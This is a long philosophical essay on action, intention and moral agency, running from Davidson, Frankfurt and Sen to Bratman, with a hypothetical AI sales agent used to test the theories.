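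Davidson's central notion is the primary reason, which consists of a pro attitude and a belief. A pro attitude is any favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and the belief is that the action, under some description, is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to a stew has a pro attitude towards improving the taste and believes that adding sage will do it. Pro attitudes include moral convictions, economic prejudices and passing urges, and the agent need not think the action worthwhile. Davidson imagined a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never believes it would be worth doing, even when he gives in.

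Davidson then added that the primary reason causes the action. His main argument was that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason, as with Larry and the cream soda. He discussed a driver who raises an arm while approaching a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it. These facts give the driver a reason to raise his arm, but they don't establish that this is why he raised it. Davidson thought that causation was the only good account available of what it means to act because of a reason.

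Some opponents replied that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson agreed that there were no such laws, but argued that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He held that a law must cover the case, but that it may describe the events in quite different terms, perhaps those of physics or neurology.

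Others argued that people know their own reasons without evidence, whereas they need evidence to know about causes. Davidson accepted that people usually don't need evidence to know their reasons, but denied that they are always right about them. Someone who poisons a man may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning. For the same reason, a machine's sincere report of its reasons would not be conclusive.

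Suppose a third sales agent values both avoiding fines and protecting buyers. Its utility function adds the two considerations together and ranks disclosure above silence. On Davidson's theory, there is a further fact about which pair of attitude and belief caused the message, or whether both pairs did. The agent's ranking does not determine that fact.

### Davidson in the laboratory

A pro attitude and a belief look much like the economist's utility and subjective probability, which Davidson knew well. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* how the philosophers Patrick Suppes and J. C. C. McKinsey brought him into a Stanford project on decision-making, paid for by the Ford Foundation and two military agencies. Neither Davidson nor Suppes had run an experiment, so they recruited Sidney Siegel, who was finishing a doctorate in psychology. In 1954 the three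 had nineteen students gamble for small sums, and in 1957 published the results as a book, *Decision Making*.

Choices between gambles were hard to interpret because they depend on two unknowns, how much the person values the prizes and how likely they think each one is. An earlier experiment at Harvard, by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, had assumed that people's subjective probabilities match the real odds. Davidson and his colleagues instead used an idea of Frank Ramsey's. One bet might pay $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and another the reverse. Someone who is indifferent between them must think rain as likely as not. The experimenter can then use bets on rain to measure the person's utilities, and use those utilities to measure other subjective probabilities.

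Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents. Suppose the experimenters have already found that winning 11 cents has a utility of about 3 for some student. They now offer one gamble that gives an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning x, and another that gives an even chance of winning 6 cents or 11 cents. If the student is indifferent, then

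½u(−4) + ½u(x) = ½u(6) + ½u(11).

This gives −1 + u(x) = 1 + 3, so u(x) = 5. One student switched from the second gamble to the first when x was between 14 and 18 cents. A student who cared only about average winnings would have switched at 21 cents.

Fifteen of the nineteen students made choices that passed the checks needed to treat these numbers as a measure of utility. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and asked for advice. The experimenters also tested the subjective probabilities of seven students with a four-sided die. Five gave consistent results, and four of these five treated a one-in-four chance as less likely than it was. The economic model fitted most of these students fairly well within a narrow range of small bets, once the experimenters stopped assuming that the students accepted the official odds.

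Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes also introduced what economists call the money-pump argument. Suppose a man prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. If he has c, he'll pay a little to swap it for b, then pay again to swap b for a, and again to swap a for c. He has now paid three times and has c again. Yet when Davidson and Suppes offered classical records as prizes to seven music students, the students' preferences were circular so often that it was hard even to rank the records. Moscati suggests that most of the students probably found the records too similar.

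In a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson repeatedly offered people the same set of options, disguised so that they could not remember their earlier choices. They received no feedback, but their choices became steadily more consistent and were nearly free of cycles after six sessions. A theory that assumes fixed preferences could not have predicted this, since the act of choosing had changed later choices. When Davidson took each person's most frequent choice from every pair as their real preference, almost all the inconsistencies vanished. He could not find a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

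Wasson and colleagues also got an orderly ranking when they pooled the choices of language models, but they warned that it hid inconsistencies. Davidson had better grounds for suspecting that his subjects had stable underlying values, because their choices also became more consistent from one session to the next. But he took the result to show how easily an observer can interpret choices as rational, and he thought that observers have to do this to some extent. If somebody seems to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a all at once, it is unclear what would convince an observer that these are their preferences rather than slips or changes of mind.

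Davidson therefore held that having preferences at all requires some coherence. He thought Ramsey's theory went a long way towards a scientific account of behaviour, but he did not think it could become as precise as physics. For example, an experimenter who records that someone chose an apple must assume that the person believed they were choosing an apple, and perhaps that they were choosing it as the best in the box rather than the largest. Interpreting the choice requires understanding the person's beliefs and words as well as their preferences.

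### The climber and deviant causal chains

In 1963 Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for an action to be intentional. By 1973 he had given up, largely because of cases like that of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open, yet he did not let go intentionally.

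Philosophers call such a route from attitudes to behaviour a deviant causal chain. The route can also go wrong outside the body. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman shoots at somebody and misses badly, but the shot stampedes some wild pigs, which kill his target.

David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent had worked it out in his practical reasoning. The gunman expected the trigger to fire the gun and the bullet to kill the victim; he did not expect the pigs to be involved. Davidson was unsure whether this proposal fully dealt with such cases, and he thought it could not deal with the climber, whose causal chain goes wrong between his attitudes and the movement of his hand. Requiring that the climber also want to loosen his grip at that moment doesn't help, because that desire could unnerve him too.

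Paul Churchland tried to state a law of action. If a person wants something, thinks some action is the best way to get it, has no overriding desire, and knows how to perform the action and is able to, then they perform it. Davidson objected that a person might meet every condition and never put the desire and the belief together. He also saw no way to tell which desire is overriding except by waiting to see which one the person acts on.

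In "Intending" (1978), Davidson said that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", and called the account incomplete and unsatisfactory. He also dropped his earlier view that talk of an intention does not refer to any state of the agent. Because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start, he concluded that intending must be a state separate from the action and the reasons for it. Michael Bratman later made such states central to his theory of planning.

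Christopher Peacocke in 1979 and John Bishop in 1989 developed a more promising response, which requires the behaviour to be sensitive to the details of what the agent intends. If the climber had decided to let go slowly, or with the left hand first, an intentional release would have followed the new plan, whereas a nervous spasm would not. The remaining difficulty arises when a second person, such as a neurologist, reads the climber's intention and moves the climber's hand to match it in every detail. The movement is then sensitive to the intention, but it is unclear whether the climber has let go or the neurologist has made him do so.

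A similar accident could happen to the harm-sensitive sales agent. Suppose its forecast of an injury overloads the software, which crashes and automatically emails the buyer an error log that mentions the fault. The agent ranked disclosure first and disclosure occurred, but a ranking does not show how it led to the disclosure. An investigator could repeat the test with a buyer who reads only Spanish, since an intentional warning should then be in Spanish, while the log's language would not change. Any definition of intention, including the formal ones researchers have since proposed for AI systems, has to exclude such accidents.

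### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), Frankfurt argued against the causal theory of action. He accepted that actions may have causes, but denied that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes something an action. He thought it depends instead on whether the agent is guiding the movement while it happens. He gave the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, they may never touch the controls, but they are still guiding the car because they are ready to intervene.

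Frankfurt also argued that creatures without sophisticated minds can act. Butterfill reconstructs the argument in *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*. A spider that walks across its web is doing something, while a spider that somebody drags across the web is not. The same contrast exists in human life. Spiders do not deliberate or have intentions, so intention can't explain the contrast in spiders. If the contrast is the same in humans, intention can't explain it there either.

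One could argue that the two contrasts differ. A spider's walk and a person's walk to work may both be purposive, while only the person's is intentional. Butterfill first regarded the claim that spiders lack intentions as fairly safe, but *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* reopens the question in light of research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take detours to reach prey they can't see along the way, which is at least some reason to doubt the claim.

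Frankfurt also has to explain what guidance is. Butterfill points out that the web guides the spider's steps, and that the pedals of a motorised exercise bike guide the legs of anyone strapped to it. Frankfurt therefore needs the guidance to come from the agent. He was aware of the problem, noting that a person's pupils adjust to the light without the person guiding them. But saying when guidance belongs to the agent comes close to answering the original question of what makes a movement someone's action.

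Guidance requires control over behaviour while it is under way, so ranking the options is not enough. If the buyer misunderstands the warning and the sales agent rephrases it until the buyer understands, the agent meets at least part of this requirement. Both the fine-sensitive and the harm-sensitive agent could do this, and a spider could also guide its behaviour in its own way. Guidance may therefore be enough for action, but it does not establish moral agency.

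### The willing addict, the unwilling addict and the wanton

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt had already described a capacity that he thought persons have and spiders lack. Lecture notes from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

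Frankfurt distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want that desire to lead to taking it, and so has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compared different addicts, each of whom takes the drug:

- The unwilling addict has a craving and also a desire to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins, the addict can say that it moved them against their will.
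- The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins. Frankfurt used "wanton" for any creature without second-order volitions, including all non-human animals and young children.
- The willing addict is delighted with the craving and wants it to be effective. If it faded, this addict would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

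A wanton can be rational and deliberate carefully about how to get what it wants. Frankfurt therefore did not think rationality made someone a person, and reserved the word for those with second-order volitions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* raises the fair objection that this seems stipulative, since most people would still call an adult human without such volitions a person.

The willing addict matters most for responsibility. This addict would take the drug whatever they wanted their will to be, so in Frankfurt's terms their will is not free. But they take the drug because they want to, and they want to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt concluded that they act of their own free will and can be morally responsible, even if they could not have done otherwise. Critics ask whether it matters how a person's desires came to match the will they want, since an upbringing like JoJo's could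 produce that match. The same question would apply to a machine if training gave it both its motives and its approval of them.

An economist who watched only their drug purchases could attribute the same preferences to all these addicts. The difference might appear if they were offered a cure for the craving. The unwilling addict would want it and the willing addict would refuse it. But the wanton might also buy the cure, just because the drug was expensive. Choices about one's own desires are therefore evidence of second-order volitions, but not proof of them. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen developed the related idea of ranking preference rankings.

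The harm-sensitive sales agent could be a wanton, moved by the buyer's safety but with no attitude towards being moved by it. It could still be a wanton if it refused an update that would remove this concern, because it might refuse only to prevent the injuries it foresees. Second-order volitions also don't have to be moral, so a fine-sensitive agent could fully endorse being moved by fines alone.

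### The regress objection

Gary Watson attacked the hierarchy in "Free Agency" (1975). Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so it is unclear why they should be any more the person's own than first-order desires are. If an unwilling addict's craving can be alien to the addict, the addict's desire about that craving could be too. Someone could also be a wanton about their second-order desires. A third-order desire could endorse the second-order one, but it would need endorsement as well.

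Frankfurt had anticipated the threat of an endless series in 1971. In MIT OpenCourseWare's (2019) summary, his answer is that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and settles any further question about whether they want to want it. Watson thought this was arbitrary. If the commitment is just one more desire, the problem remains, and if it is something else, the hierarchy of desires does not solve the problem.

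Frankfurt later tried to explain why stopping need not be arbitrary. In 1987 he compared a decisive commitment to checking a sum. A person who is confident that further checks would give the same answer has a good reason to stop, although they could always check again. In 1992 he added that the person must be satisfied with the desire, meaning they have no inclination to change how things stand. This stops the regress, because being satisfied does not require another desire. But a person can also be satisfied because of apathy or skilful conditioning, and it is less clear that their satisfaction would then make the desire their own.

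Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they value, meaning what they judge to be good or worth doing. He thought people act freely when their values move them, and unfreely when a desire overrides those values. A dieter's craving for cake conflicts with the dieter's values because the dieter judges that eating the cake would be bad, not merely because the dieter has another desire about the craving. Critics replied that people can also feel detached from their own value judgments, and Watson later accepted that someone may wholeheartedly do what they do not judge best.

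Engineers could train a sales agent to approve of its concern for buyers, to approve of that approval, and so on. If Watson's objection is right, none of these approvals would by itself make the concern the agent's own. On his alternative, an investigator would have to find out whether the agent judges the buyer's safety worth protecting, and whether that judgment moves it to mention the fault.

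## Does the economic model misdescribe agents? Sen's critique of 1977 and the replies

Watson separated what people value from what they merely want, but a single ranking of options does not distinguish the two. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists use one preference ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare, opinion of what ought to happen and actual choices. Sen thought that someone who saw no difference between these things might choose consistently but would also be a bit of a fool.

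### How self-interest entered the model

Sen began with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth didn't believe this about people in general. He called the typical man of his century "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". But he thought the principle was roughly right for war and trade, and he wanted to settle the old question of whether purely selfish people who trade freely produce a good result for everyone. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn were still working on a version of this question in 1971. Selfishness is a premise of the question, so economists can try to answer it without asking whether people really are selfish.

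Edgeworth also treated utilitarianism, which gives everyone's happiness equal weight, as the only alternative to selfishness. Sen pointed out that people act for the sake of their families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes too, so even if few people are utilitarians, it doesn't follow that most are egoists.

Economists can also make everyone self-interested by definition. If a person's own utility is defined as the number that represents their revealed preferences, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". The clergyman Joseph Butler argued against this kind of reasoning in 1726. He held that people who enjoy helping a friend must already care how the friend is doing, because otherwise helping would give them no pleasure.

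Economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour, which Sen called "a remarkably mute theory". He granted that the theory isn't empty, since people could turn out to choose inconsistently, but inconsistency is hard to establish in daily life. Someone who buys fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday may be inconsistent, may like variety or may have changed their mind about fish.

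### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment as forms of concern for others. A person who feels sick at knowing that others are tortured has sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it has commitment. Acting from sympathy is egoistic in one sense, because it can relieve the helper's own distress. On Sen's narrow definition, people act from commitment when they choose an option that they expect to leave them worse off than another they could have chosen.

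Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is upset and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, perhaps to a rule about good manners.

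The narrow definition leaves out people who do their duty when it is also best for them. Sen therefore suggested a wider one that also covers people who would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it no longer served their welfare best. Abolishing the fine for hiding a fault creates such a situation. Sen warned that claims about what a person would have chosen are hard to check, even when the person is oneself.

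Economists can fit sympathy into their models by adding other people's welfare to the utility function. Commitment is more disruptive because it involves what Sen called counter-preferential choice. If people sometimes choose an option that isn't the best one for them, economists can't infer people's welfare from their choices the way they do in traditional models.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in their expected welfare. He also points out that sympathy can be just a feeling, as when someone is glad of a stranger's good luck but has no choice to make about it. His reading makes it easier to apply Sen's distinction to machines. If a sales agent has no welfare, nothing it does can leave it worse off, so the narrow definition of commitment can't apply to it. An investigator could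 still ask whether the agent mentioned the fault for the sake of the buyer's safety.

Sen accepted that commitment rarely matters when people buy groceries, with exceptions such as boycotts of South African avocados. It matters more for public goods such as parks. If the government charges people according to how much they say they would benefit from a park, each person can pay less by understating the benefit. Economists had designed payment schemes to give people an incentive to be honest, on the assumption that people otherwise give whatever answer benefits them most. Sen mocked that assumption with a story about a stranger who asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, planning to open the letter and look for something valuable.

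An employer can't supervise everything, and Sen thought that running an organisation entirely on personal gain was practically impossible. The principal-agent model describes what an employer can achieve with pay and monitoring. In Sen's view, most employers also rely on attitudes to work that neither creates.

### Rankings of rankings

People sometimes complain that economic theory has too much structure for simple human beings. Sen thought it had too little. He proposed that economists describe a person by ranking whole rankings of the available actions. Take four of them:

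- M is the ranking that the person's morality recommends.
- C is the ranking that their actual choices reveal.
- A is their own welfare, including the pleasures and pains of sympathy.
- B is their own interests with sympathy left out.

A person's morality might put these in the order M, C, A, B. They then fall short of what they think is right but do better than if they only looked after themselves, and self-interest with some sympathy is better than self-interest without it. An observer can learn at most C from watching the person's choices, and has to talk to them to learn the rest. The same device can express the wish to enjoy smoking less, which brings it close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

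It also raises a problem close to Watson's objection to Frankfurt. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, consider an unwilling addict like Frankfurt's. On the economic model, the addict's preferences are merely inconsistent, and changing either one would remove the inconsistency. The model gives no reason to favor the higher-order preference. Sen's rankings can record that a person thinks one set of preferences better than another, but the authority of that judgment has to come from something other than the ranking.

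Sen used the idea to explain why people often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Some game theorists concluded that people who cooperate in experiments haven't understood the game, but Sen thought they might understand it better than the theory allows. A player could ask what preferences she would like both players to have, and then act as if she had them. An observer would infer that she prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, which may not be true.

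### Is the model either trivial or false?

Critics have developed Sen's complaints into a dilemma for the claim that people maximise utility. If "utility" covers whatever an agent consistently chooses, the claim fits everyone and explains little. If it means the agent's own interests, the claim is informative but often false, as people show when they keep promises that go against their interests or give honest directions to strangers.

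I think economists would be right to call this too quick.

Economists can let preferences be about anything and still require them to stay the same from one choice to the next. For example, if the harm-sensitive sales agent really minds injuring a buyer as much as losing 150, it won't mention the fault when silence would gain it 500. An economist who finds that it does may add a term for honesty, but must then test the new function on fresh choices. McPherson (1984) also thought economists could overcome the problem of altruism. He saw a much deeper problem in their assumption that each person has a single, stable and consistent set of wants.

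Some commitments don't fit even this looser model. An agent might refuse to take any chance of injuring a buyer, however small, for any sum of money. This violates the continuity condition, because no gamble between the money and the injury is as good to the agent as going without the money, so no expected-utility function can represent its choices. Few people are like this, since most drive cars and so accept a small chance of injuring someone.

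Sen later gave a more everyday example. A polite guest leaves the last apple in a bowl and takes nothing, but takes an apple if there are two. No fixed ranking of an apple and nothing allows both choices. Economists usually reply that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. That makes the guest consistent again, but an observer who redescribes the outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit has gone back to defining utility so that every choice maximizes it. Economists therefore need independent evidence of politeness, such as what the guest does when eating alone.

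### Hausman's single ranking

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, agrees with Sen that choices don't define preferences. In one of his examples, Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't reveal that he prefers death to life with Juliet. Players in a game also have preferences between outcomes that none of them could choose alone.

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, rejects expected advantage as a definition of preference too. He takes preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning a person's own judgments that one option is better than another, considering everything they think matters. On this view, the boy who would have taken the small apple doesn't choose against his preferences, because his manners are part of why he prefers it, all things considered. Hausman (2005), in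 *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, had already argued that this single notion serves Sen's purposes better than several would, and that economists should keep it and study the many things that determine preferences.

Hausman's account isn't trivial, because it treats preferences as states of mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices, and an economist can be wrong about those. But it also concedes a good deal to Sen, because the harm-sensitive agent's ranking doesn't show whether it puts disclosure first out of sympathy, commitment or fear, and we need to know which to judge its moral agency.

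Erik Angner argued in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition of preferences that Hausman wants. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), Hausman defends his view against Angner and others, and still calls revealed preference theory completely untenable.

### Pettit on goals

Sen went further in the 1980s. He denied that people always choose in pursuit of their own goals, even when unselfish goals are counted. He later gave the example of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun in a window seat. A neighbour wants to play a computer game and asks him to lower the blind because the sun makes the screen hard to see. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time, but lowers the blind anyway.

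Philip Pettit replied in 2005 that commitment might either modify a person's goals or displace them. If it modifies them, the passenger now has the goal of obliging the neighbour. Economists have no difficulty with that, because they don't restrict what people's goals may be. If it displaces them, the passenger acts on the neighbour's goal without adopting it. Pettit found this very hard to accept, because people ordinarily explain an intentional action by the agent's own goal and a belief about how to achieve it, much as Davidson did.

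Sen's answer was that the passenger follows a rule of considerate behaviour and need not want the neighbour to play the game. Pettit can reply that being considerate is then the passenger's goal. This is plausible, but if following any rule counts as having a goal, "goal" becomes as elastic as "utility" was. Some of Sen's defenders appeal instead to joint action. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, each acts on a goal they share, and splitting that goal into two private ones that happen to match may distort what they are doing.

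Pettit's argument shows that committed action can still be goal-seeking. It leaves open whether a person can weigh the goal of such an action against other goals at some rate of exchange, as an expected-utility function requires.

### Economics without minds

Many economists would say that the model never described what Sen's critics and defenders are arguing about. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued most bluntly, in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), that economists make no assumptions about how the brain works, so findings about the brain can't refute economic models. Francesco Guala took a middle position in 2019. He described preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have very different causes, which would explain why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are.

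This goes beyond Friedman's "as if" defence, because it concerns what economists are talking about as well as how to judge their theories. It is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but economists who give it can't also use the model to explain why somebody acted. They can report that a sales agent's choices fit a certain utility function, and they have to leave its motives to someone else. On this reading the model doesn't misdescribe moral agents, because it leaves out what makes them moral agents.

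### Anderson and Nussbaum on reasons and values

Sparks and Wright distinguish the complaint that economic models predict badly from the complaint that they rest on false assumptions about what people have reason to do. Accurate predictions wouldn't satisfy critics who make the second complaint, for which Sparks and Wright cite the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Martha Nussbaum.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. Acting rationally partly means expressing the right attitude, so someone who treats a friend as a useful contact makes a mistake even if the friend is never worse off for it. Anderson applied this to economists who estimate the value of a life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs.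 A worker may take such a job because they feel responsible for supporting their family, without agreeing that the pay is what their life is worth.

Nussbaum's 1997 article "Flawed Foundations" criticized what its subtitle calls a particular type of economics, above all the type that influenced American law. She argued that goods differ in quality as well as quantity, that people can reason about their ends and not only about the means to them, and that unjust conditions can shape what people want. A woman whose family has always told her that education isn't for women may not want any, and an economist who takes her preference as given will find nothing wrong with her situation.

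Economists have a fair reply to part of this. A utility function represents a ranking, and someone can rank a holiday above a new sofa without thinking that they contain different amounts of the same thing. The objection is stronger when the economist uses the numbers as prices. The figure of 150 for the harm-sensitive agent implies that it would let a buyer come to harm for 151. Anderson would say that an agent with that policy doesn't respect the buyer, however rarely anyone offers it 151. An economist can describe the policy exactly but can't say within the model what is wrong with it, because the model's standard is structural rationality and Anderson and Nussbaum are asking about substantive rationality.

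### The day-care fines

A regulator can use Becker's formula to predict what a fine does if everything else stays the same. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested whether the rest does stay the same. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

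| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The small further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant.

The popular explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents had felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher, but now they could pay for her time. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces an existing motive. Suppose that coming late is worth 25 shekels to a father, and that imposing on the teacher bothers him as much as losing 30. He comes on time, because lateness would leave him 5 worse off. A fine of 10 should leave him 15 worse off if he is late. But if paying the fine removes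 his guilt, lateness leaves him 15 better off. If the fine is then dropped and the guilt doesn't return, lateness leaves him 25 better off. An economist can model this, but only by letting the fine change the father's preferences as well as his costs.

Gneezy and Rustichini also gave an explanation that needs no guilt. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. The manager might even expel the child. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do, and they still believed it after she withdrew the fine. Perfectly selfish and rational parents would behave this way. The researchers said their data couldn't refute either explanation. They admitted that the one based on social norms needed three norms, including "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain three facts.

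They found some support for it in another experiment, where nobody had to fear expulsion. People received 60 shekels to answer fifty questions from an IQ test, and those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. The first day-care study also had only weekly figures for each centre, which didn't show whether many parents were late a little more often or a few were late every day. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) designed a follow-up to address this gap.

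Fines for late parents don't always backfire. A French city introduced them in its municipal day-care centres, and a year later lateness had fallen, the opposite of the result in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could still exclude a child as a last resort. Both explanations can accommodate this result. The threat of exclusion meant that parents couldn't take the fine as the worst possible outcome, and the focus on staff made it harder to see the fine as a price.

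Reviews of other experiments are mixed too. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task tended to spend less time on it afterwards, when they were free to choose. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. In 2012, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives sometimes weakened people's concern for others and sometimes strengthened it.

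These results bear on agency in general if the fine changed what parents thought they were doing. In Anscombe's terms, the same late arrival could be intentional under the description "imposing on the teacher" in January and "using the paid extra time" in March. For any agent that acts under descriptions, a new incentive may change the description as well as the payoff, and an economist who tracks only the payoff will miss the change in description.

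The particular changes are facts about human beings. An agent might lack guilt, gratitude and the rules about favours and still act for moral reasons. A parent who always came on time out of concern for the teacher would be no less of an agent than the parents whom the fine affected. Crowding out is therefore a poor test of moral agency. If a sales agent told buyers about faults before any fine existed, and stopped after the government introduced a fine and then abolished it, it would have behaved like the Haifa parents. An investigator would still have to find out whether it had stopped caring about buyers or had only learned how little the government would do.

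## Planning, self-government and answering to reasons, 1987 to 2009

Sen and his critics argued mostly about what goes into an agent's ranking of its options. From the late 1980s, several philosophers turned to what agents do with their motives. Michael Bratman studied how people make plans and stick to them. David Velleman asked what in a person takes sides when motives conflict, and Christine Korsgaard argued that people need a principle for deciding which motives to act on. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what sort of control makes someone responsible for an action.

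### Bratman on plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans. He began with intentions about the future, whereas Anscombe and Davidson had concentrated on what a person is doing now. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gave two reasons why people don't decide everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, which they may not have when the moment comes, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

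Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will fly, but he still has to decide how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he also plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out. He weighs only the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting, comparing speed and convenience with cost.

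His plans therefore filter the options he considers. For this to work, they must be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he must settle the means in time. If he still has no way of reaching the airport when he has to leave, he is incoherent in the same way as the shopper who intends to buy groceries but not to get on the bike.

Sticking to a plan, as Bratman does, differs from maximising utility, even if an economist counts his friend's company as one of the payoffs. Suppose he hears about the limousine after arranging to meet his friend. In invented numbers, the limousine is worth 10 to him, the cab 7 and the bus 5, and missing his friend would take away 2. If he added everything up, he would take the limousine, for a total of 8. Because he has already ruled it out, he takes the cab and ends up 1 worse off. But if rethinking his afternoon would have taken time and trouble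 worth 3 to him, he was right not to reconsider.

The economist can add the time and effort of thinking to the calculation, but the agent would then have to work out whether each calculation was worth making, which also takes time. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits that determine when they reopen a question, and that such habits are reasonable if they serve a person's desires well enough in the long run. This amends the economic model more than it refutes it, since the habits are still judged by how well they satisfy desires.

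### Why intentions are not desires and beliefs

A person can rationally want to see a film tonight and also want to go to a concert that is on at the same time, but cannot rationally intend to do both while knowing that this is impossible. A desire is also only one influence on what someone does, while an intention normally determines what they do when the time comes.

Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), adds that people sometimes decide in advance between conflicting options they find equally attractive. Someone who likes two bookshops equally may decide at breakfast to visit the first, and then plan a route and lunch around it. A utility function assigns both shops the same value all day, so it can't explain why the person heads for the first.

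A person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Bratman imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. Trying for both still makes sense because it improves the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target, they do so intentionally, but they can't have intended to hit it. They had the same attitude to the second target, and intending to hit both would have been irrational. Showing that a machine did something intentionally is therefore not enough to show that the act itself was part of a plan.

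### When to change one's mind

Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which a person should revise whenever the facts turn out differently. Bratman thought this made intentions too easy to revise. Someone who has decided to go to the theatre may sensibly buy tickets that cost a little more than expected, without reconsidering whether to go to a concert instead. It is also easier to make plans with friends who rarely reconsider such decisions.

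Bratman did not think that an intention creates a new reason of the ordinary kind. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. Someone to whom it becomes obvious that they would gain from changing a plan, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking it, ought to reconsider unless they have grounds to distrust their own judgment.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this last claim. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes people sick but does no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not the person later drinks. By the afternoon there is no reason to drink, and a sensible person can foresee this, so it is hard to see how they could form the intention. Edward McClennen argued that people should be "resolute" and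 drink, because only those with such a policy get the money. Bratman disagreed, because by the afternoon not drinking will obviously be better.

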